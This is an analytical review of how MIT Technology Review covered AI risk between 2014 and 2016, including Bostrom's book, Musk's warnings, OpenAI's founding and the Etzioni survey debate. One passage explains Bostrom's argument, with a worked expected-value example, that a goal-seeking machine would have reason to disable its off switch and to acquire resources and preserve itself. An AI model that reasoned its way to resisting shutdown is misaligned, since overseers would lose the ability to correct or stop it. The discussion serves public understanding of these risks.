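DeepMind had made Google agree to set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of its technology. The news site The Information reported this first. Bianca Bosker confirmed it for the Huffington Post in *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction* (2014), published on 29 January, the same day as Regalado's article. Regalado didn't mention the board, but he may have finished writing before he heard of it, so the omission is not strong evidence that he thought it unimportant.

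Regalado had less excuse for missing Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder. Legg had discussed the dangers of AI in an interview with Alexander Kruel in 2011, a year after DeepMind was formed, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. (Regalado wrote that the company was founded "two years ago", which was more than a year too late.) Bosker quoted Legg as saying that human extinction would probably occur eventually, that technology would likely play a part, and that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

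Those quotations make Legg sound more certain than he was. He went on to say that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. He put the chance of extinction within a year at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and thought nobody had a good estimate. Even 5% is a very high probability for the end of humanity, and Legg was helping to build the technology. He also thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

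In another answer, Legg said that researchers paid too little attention to the risk, but he feared that once they took it seriously, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. That fear was directly relevant to Regalado, who was then reporting on a race to hire researchers. If he had included Legg's warning alongside Bengio's reassurance, readers would have learned that experts disagreed, including experts whom Google had just hired.

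The magazine later covered the ethics board in its December profile of Hassabis. The passage, which 9to5Google quoted in *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, treated the board as a sign that Hassabis expected swift progress. He laughed that DeepMind was "still playing Atari games currently" but added that it was on "the first rungs of the ladder". When the magazine profiled the company again in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Google still hadn't named the board's members, though Hassabis said it would probably do so "shortly". In January 2017 the Guardian was still asking *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

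### Andrew Ng at Baidu

Regalado had listed Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who helped start the cat-network project, among the people Google had lured from academia. On 16 May 2014, Baidu announced that it had hired Ng as chief scientist (Beijing Review, 2014).

The magazine covered Baidu's appointment of Ng at once, and in August Robert Hof wrote a long profile, *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014). Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on Ng's laboratory in Silicon Valley and a neighbouring development office. Ng wanted 70 researchers and engineers in the laboratory by the end of 2015. Hof also reported a result that weakened Norvig's argument for joining a rich company. In 2013 Adam Coates, who followed Ng to Baidu, had led a Stanford team that roughly matched Google's cat network using ordinary graphics chips for $20,000, a fiftieth of what Google's system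 had cost.

Hof was sceptical about Baidu as a business, describing its reputation for copying American products and its falling share of Chinese searches. He also quoted a former director, Yong Liu, who had found that all 30 or so senior staff at an earlier Silicon Valley laboratory were Chinese. But he asked little about what Baidu would do with better AI. One of its neural networks learned which features of an advertisement made people click, then chose which advertisements to show and when. Baidu could charge more as a result, and its chief executive told investors that the technology had helped to lift profits. Hof reported this as a success, though the conference chair had worried about good researchers improving advertisements.

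Hof noted that China's government blocked many of Google's services, but he wrote nothing about Baidu's own censorship of search results. Commenters had already raised the issue on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in *Baidu Hires Andrew Ng*, a thread that chriskanan started in May 2014. One asked how Ng could reconcile the job with Baidu's long history of censoring searches, and another suggested that Baidu might use image recognition to find banned material hidden in pictures. Ng told Hof that AI could free people from "a lot of the mental drudgery". Hof called this "a Google-worthy goal" but did not ask about the people whose jobs consisted of that drudgery.

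### Yann LeCun at Facebook

By August 2015 the eight-person team had become a laboratory of 50 researchers, and Facebook intended to double its size. Simonite profiled its director, LeCun, that year. *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015) explained, as Hof's 2013 feature had not, how Hinton and two students won the 2012 ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points and convinced a sceptical field. They had built on LeCun's earlier work, and he still felt the result should have come from his own laboratory.

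LeCun now wanted software that could hold a conversation. His team had attached a store of facts to a neural network and trained it on simple stories about people moving between rooms. Given a very short summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, it could answer "Where was Frodo before Mount Doom?" Simonite balanced LeCun's optimism with two critics. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence argued that conversation required logic and planning, unlike the tasks neural networks did well. Gary Marcus doubted there would ever be enough data for language.

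LeCun predicted virtual helpers with an unprecedented mastery of language in two to five years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a little over seven years later, so his forecast was too early but much closer than his critics' views. Simonite warned readers that earlier optimism about AI had repeatedly proved premature, and he was right to present the forecast as a guess.

All of that scepticism was about whether the software would work. LeCun also said that the software should understand what Facebook's users "need to see regardless of whether they will enjoy it". Schroepfer had talked two years earlier of delighting people for five minutes, but LeCun, the head of the company's AI research, was now proposing that software should judge what was good for them. Simonite called the idea provocative and moved on without asking who would make that judgement. He noted that the same algorithms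 would help Facebook to filter posts and advertisements, and he wondered how much the world would benefit. He didn't raise the wider dangers of AI, although Bostrom's book had been out for a year.

### Bengio and Hinton by late 2026

Bengio no longer gives the answer he gave Regalado. In May 2023 he and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2026 Bengio published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging employees who care about safety to quit the companies that build the most capable systems.

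Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Forbes Australia reported that, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said superintelligence was closer than expected and people did not know how to control it.

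## How it treated Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings, 2014 and 2015

### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September (Chen 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). The book eventually sold more than 250,000 copies, according to REF 2021, a British assessment of university research.

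Bostrom argued that a very intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal, however trivial, though people tend to assume it would have sensible goals. His best-known example is a machine that tries to make as many paper clips as possible. Chen explained that Bostrom devised this example to correct the habit of picturing a superintelligence as an unusually clever person.

He then argued that machines with very different goals would have some of the same reasons for acting. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) lists acquiring resources, preserving itself and improving its own abilities. Suppose the paper-clip machine will make 1,000 tonnes of clips if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off first. If the chance of being switched off is 10%, its expected output is 900 tonnes. If it can disable the switch without losing any production, its expected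 output rises to 1,000 tonnes. The machine would therefore have a reason to disable the switch even if it had no fear of death, and the same reasoning would apply to a machine trying to cure cancer.

Engineers normally correct a machine that goes wrong, but Bostrom thought they might not have time. A machine that was good at AI research could improve itself, and each improvement would help it make the next. The mathematician I. J. Good had called this an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. If a program needed a year to write a version twice as capable, and each new version took half as long as the last to double capability again, any number of doublings would fit into two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each doubling were much harder than the last, as Allen and Greaves's complexity brake would suggest, people would have longer to notice their mistakes.

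The argument does not require the machine to be malicious. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) stressed that the worry was that a machine would kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else, not that it would "wake up" and want to kill them. The argument does not depend on a date either, and Bostrom wrote that he was not claiming the world was "on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence".

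Reviewers did find weak points. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* noted that nobody could say exactly what intelligence was, which made any forecast very uncertain. That is a better objection to forecasts than to the argument about goals, which is more vulnerable because it assumes a machine that pursues only one fixed aim. A system with limited or competing aims might leave its off switch alone, and in 2014 nobody had a machine capable enough to test this.

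### Musk's tweets, speech and grant

Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* quotes his message: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." He also wrote that he hoped people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

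On Friday 24 October Musk went further at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aerospace department. He was answering a question from the audience, according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, when he guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. *Summoning The Demon* (2014), a blog post from the following week, reproduces the comparison that made the headlines, in which AI research is like summoning a demon and a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control it. Musk also said that governments should begin to regulate AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* In January 2015 he gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe to the Future of Life Institute, a separate organisation from Bostrom's.

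Musk's comparison of AI to a demon was memorable, but it gave a misleading picture of Bostrom's book, because demons are malevolent and Bostrom's machine is not. Musk's story was closer to Bostrom's view in that someone who summons something powerful may be wrong to think he can control it.

Other publications reacted quickly. By mid-September, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, had linked to reviews of Bostrom's book in the Economist, the Financial Times, the Guardian and the Telegraph. Kedmey (2014) covered Musk's speech for Time in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, which Fortune republished on the Monday after the speech.

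A search found little MIT Technology Review coverage of Bostrom or Musk in 2014, though there may have been more. Musk had spoken at MIT, which owns the magazine. The December profile of Demis Hassabis did cover Google's planned ethics board, which would consider "the possible downsides of advanced artificial intelligence", but the passage did not specify the downsides. A 9to5Google blogger quoted the passage and added the connection to Musk and Hawking.

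### Ford's essay, February 2015

In February 2015 the magazine published a full essay on the book, Paul Ford's *Our Fear of Artificial Intelligence*. Ford, a writer and programmer, treated the subject partly as cultural history. In a passage excerpted by Longreads (2015), he began with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that people could teach a machine like a child. He then covered the films *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, *Westworld* and *WarGames*, the "AI winters" when research money dried up, and the ideas of Vinge, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Ford presented Hawking and Musk as the "exact opposite" of such optimists.

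In *A Difficult Topic* (2015), a short piece for the website Edge, Bostrom complained that "for some bizarre reason" people felt they had to bring up science fiction whenever they discussed the future of machine intelligence. Ford had a reasonable excuse for doing so, since he was writing about fear and films had shaped it. But he also wrote that audiences came to expect computers to speak and think, "and thus to do evil", and a reader with that picture in mind would have trouble with an argument about side effects.

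Ford explained self-improvement fairly well. He wrote that a computer able to devise its own ways of reaching a goal could probably examine itself, rewrite its software to become more intelligent, and before long design its own hardware. He attributed this reasoning to Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil. This attribution made Bostrom look like a pessimist about the future they described, although much of what was new in his book concerned goals.

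Ford also presented two experts who disagreed. Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, thought that nobody needed to worry about malevolent AI for a few hundred years, though Bostrom's argument did not depend on AI being malevolent or on when it would arrive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, shared Bostrom's concern. He compared AI research with nuclear fusion research, where researchers treat containment as a central part of the job. Russell had written the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig, the Google research director whom Regalado interviewed in 2014.

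The essay still reassured at least some readers. Cosmos' *Do we really need to worry about artificial intelligence?* called it a "reality check" and took Ford to be suggesting there was nothing to worry about yet. MIT Technology Review encouraged that reading in its summary under the headline, which said that a true AI might ruin the world, but only if one was possible at all.

### Simonite's interview, April 2015

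Two months later Tom Simonite interviewed Bostrom under the headline *AI Doomsayer Says His Ideas Are Catching On*. The question-and-answer format let Bostrom make his own case and have the last word. The introduction, which Siegel (2015) reposted in *Oxford Prof. Nick Bostrom wants companies like Google and Facebook to help*, included Bostrom's claim that major technology companies were listening to his warnings about investing in "AI safety" research. The quotation marks suggest the editors did not expect readers to know the term.

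That was news because a year earlier Regalado had asked what a company might do with a true AI and had ended with Bengio's advice not to worry. Now the companies themselves were apparently taking an interest. But the headline stressed that the idea was catching on, which is a separate question from whether it was right.

"Doomsayer" was also a poor description, because Bostrom was warning of a disaster that he thought people could prevent. He told the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) that "it would be a tragedy if this kind of superintelligence were never developed". In his book, he looks forward to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment" if people succeed in controlling the technology. He did invite the label a little by titling one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" and suggesting that the answer might be yes.

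### OpenAI's founding, December 2015

On 11 December 2015 Musk, the investor Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that would develop AI to benefit humanity. The magazine covered it the next day in *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The reporter, who had spent the week at the NIPS conference in Montreal, began by contrasting the "hand-wringing" over super-intelligent AI with the "little practical effort" made to deal with its dangers.

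That is an understatement. Ford had reported Musk's $10 million grant in the same magazine in February, and in July the Future of Life Institute had announced funding for 37 research projects. The phrase "billion-dollar nonprofit", on the other hand, was an exaggeration. The announcement, reposted by the Future of Life Institute (2015), said donors had committed $1 billion in total, but that OpenAI expected to spend "only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". It also listed Bengio as an adviser.

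The reporter wrote that many researchers were "starting to think about the long-term implications of AI", and the conference had held a symposium on ethical questions from unemployment to the survival of the human race. But most of the technical papers described new algorithms and mathematics, which the reporter called "hardly the kind of thing to make you worry". The reporter added that deep learning had made amazing progress with images and speech, but that matching even a toddler's intelligence would probably take much more.

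The article judged a long-term danger by what researchers had presented that week. If very capable machines are coming, we would expect to see mathematical papers on better learning methods along the way, so the papers' dullness wasn't evidence either way. The reporter concluded that it wasn't "a bad time to talk about the implications" and that OpenAI would be interesting to watch.

The article quoted OpenAI's aim that AI be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" but did not examine it. Wide distribution addresses the worry that one company will have too much power. It does little about a machine with badly chosen goals, and could make that problem worse if more people can build one. Anyone who had read Bostrom's book could have raised this objection with the founders.

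Lashinsky (2015) covered the same announcement for Fortune in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*. He asked whether readers were frightened of machines dominating humankind and answered "Me neither", because history suggested that people end up harnessing technology. The MIT reporter at least treated the researchers' concern as worth reporting.

### Jobs and self-driving cars

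The magazine wrote about more immediate harms with much more confidence. In June 2013 its editor David Rotman published *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs*, in which he described the MIT economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's argument that machines were eliminating jobs faster than the economy created them. They pointed out that American productivity had kept rising after 2000 while employment stagnated. Rotman also interviewed economists who doubted that technology was to blame. In *Who Will Own the Robots?* (June 2015) he turned to inequality and argued that the outcome would depend on who owned the machines.

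In October 2015 the magazine's arXiv column covered a study of self-driving cars under the headline *Why Self-Driving Cars Must Be Programmed to Kill*. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues had asked several hundred people what a car should do if it could avoid a group of pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. Most approved of a car that would save more people, but they were less keen to ride in one.

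| Article | Date | Author | Harm named | Who replies or closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* | June 2013 | Rotman | Lost jobs | Rotman: many will lose |
| *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* | January 2014 | Regalado | One company's power | Bengio: true AI is still far off |
| *Our Fear of Artificial Intelligence* | February 2015 | Ford | Human extinction | Brooks doubts it, Russell shares the worry |
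| *AI Doomsayer Says His Ideas Are Catching On* | April 2015 | Simonite | Risks of advanced AI | Bostrom |
| *Who Will Own the Robots?* | June 2015 | Rotman | Lost jobs and inequality | Rotman: share ownership more widely |
| *Why Self-Driving Cars Must Be Programmed to Kill* | October 2015 | arXiv column | Deaths a car must choose between | The researchers: the matter is urgent |
| *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* | December 2015 | Magazine reporter | Unemployment to extinction | The reporter: much more progress needed |

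The headlines about jobs and cars make claims about technology, that it is destroying jobs and that cars must be programmed to kill. The headlines on Ford's essay and Simonite's interview are instead about people who are afraid or who say that doom is coming. Some of this difference is fair, because economists had employment figures to argue over and Bonnefon's team had survey answers, while nobody could collect data on a superintelligence. But the headline on jobs stated as fact something that economists in the article disputed, and no self-driving car on the road in 2015 was making the choice that the column described.

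### How other publications covered it

In November 2015, The New Yorker published *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a long profile of Bostrom that went deeper than any of these articles. It too had doom in the title, and it described him as a leading transhumanist who had brought order to ideas from a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem". It also included sceptics such as Oren Etzioni, one of the critics in Simonite's profile of LeCun. In its most revealing scene, Bostrom talked with Geoffrey Hinton, who didn't expect human-level AI for decades but was pessimistic about how governments would use it. When Bostrom asked why he carried on with the research, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". MIT Technology Review had covered Hinton's work since at least 2013, mostly writing about whether it would succeed.

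Fortune had taken the opposite line in March, when Sherman (2015) reported the views of researchers who weren't worried in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*. Joel Achenbach of the Washington Post wrote, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that people could no longer attend a technology conference without hearing about "the AI anxiety".

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz measured how the New York Times's coverage of AI changed between 1986 and mid-2016. They extracted about 8,000 paragraphs on AI from more than three million articles, then paid online workers to mark each paragraph as optimistic or pessimistic and record the particular hopes and fears in it. Optimistic coverage was two to three times as common as pessimistic coverage throughout, but fear of losing control of AI had grown to more than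 three times its share in the 1980s.

Nobody has made a similar count for MIT Technology Review, and seven articles are too few to substitute for one. In these articles, as in the Times, new worries about control appeared alongside mostly enthusiastic coverage of the technology.

### Were the experts unworried?

Many articles of the time contrasted famous outsiders such as Musk, Hawking and Gates with AI researchers who supposedly knew better. The blogger Scott Alexander objected to this in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). He complained that reporters kept quoting the same few sceptics, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, and he listed prominent researchers who were concerned about AI risk.

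His list had Turing, Good and ten living researchers, including Russell and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, had said that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". David McAllester, a former MIT professor whose methods influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, thought it prudent to consider the problem because nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

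A hand-picked list can't show how common a view is. Alexander also included people who expected a singularity soon, whether or not they feared it, and he listed Moravec, who welcomed machines replacing us. But the list still refutes the claim that real experts weren't worried. The 2014 article by Hawking, Russell and colleagues, which newspapers often treated as Hawking's alone, refutes it too. Alexander thought the two camps were closer than reporters made them seem, since both believed that human-level AI was a long way off and neither wanted to ban research. They disagreed about whether to start work on the problem now.

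In the autumn of 2016, the magazine published an article by Etzioni headlined *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next ten years, six people chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.

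Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and took the result as evidence that experts saw no threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI dates to 2 November 2016. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They noted that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

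They were right about the survey. Expecting a danger in 40 years is not the same as denying it, and they pointed out that the same reasoning would dismiss climate change. The magazine seems to have reconsidered the headline too, because AI Impacts later found the article under the title *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*. The new title is milder, but Etzioni's single question doesn't support it either.

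Their evidence was weaker than they made it sound. They cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 replied, and people who took the subject seriously may have been more likely to do so. The survey shows that some leading researchers were concerned, but it is a poor measure of how many. Researchers remain divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

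Dafoe and Russell also answered the complaint that people who warn about AI forget its benefits. They wrote that an engineer who studies how a nuclear reactor might melt down has not forgotten about cheap electricity. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The story is a good warning against certainty, though AI researchers had also confidently predicted rapid success many times and been wrong.

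The magazine printed a response from Etzioni below their article, which gave him the last word. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work but did not defend his inference from the survey. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.
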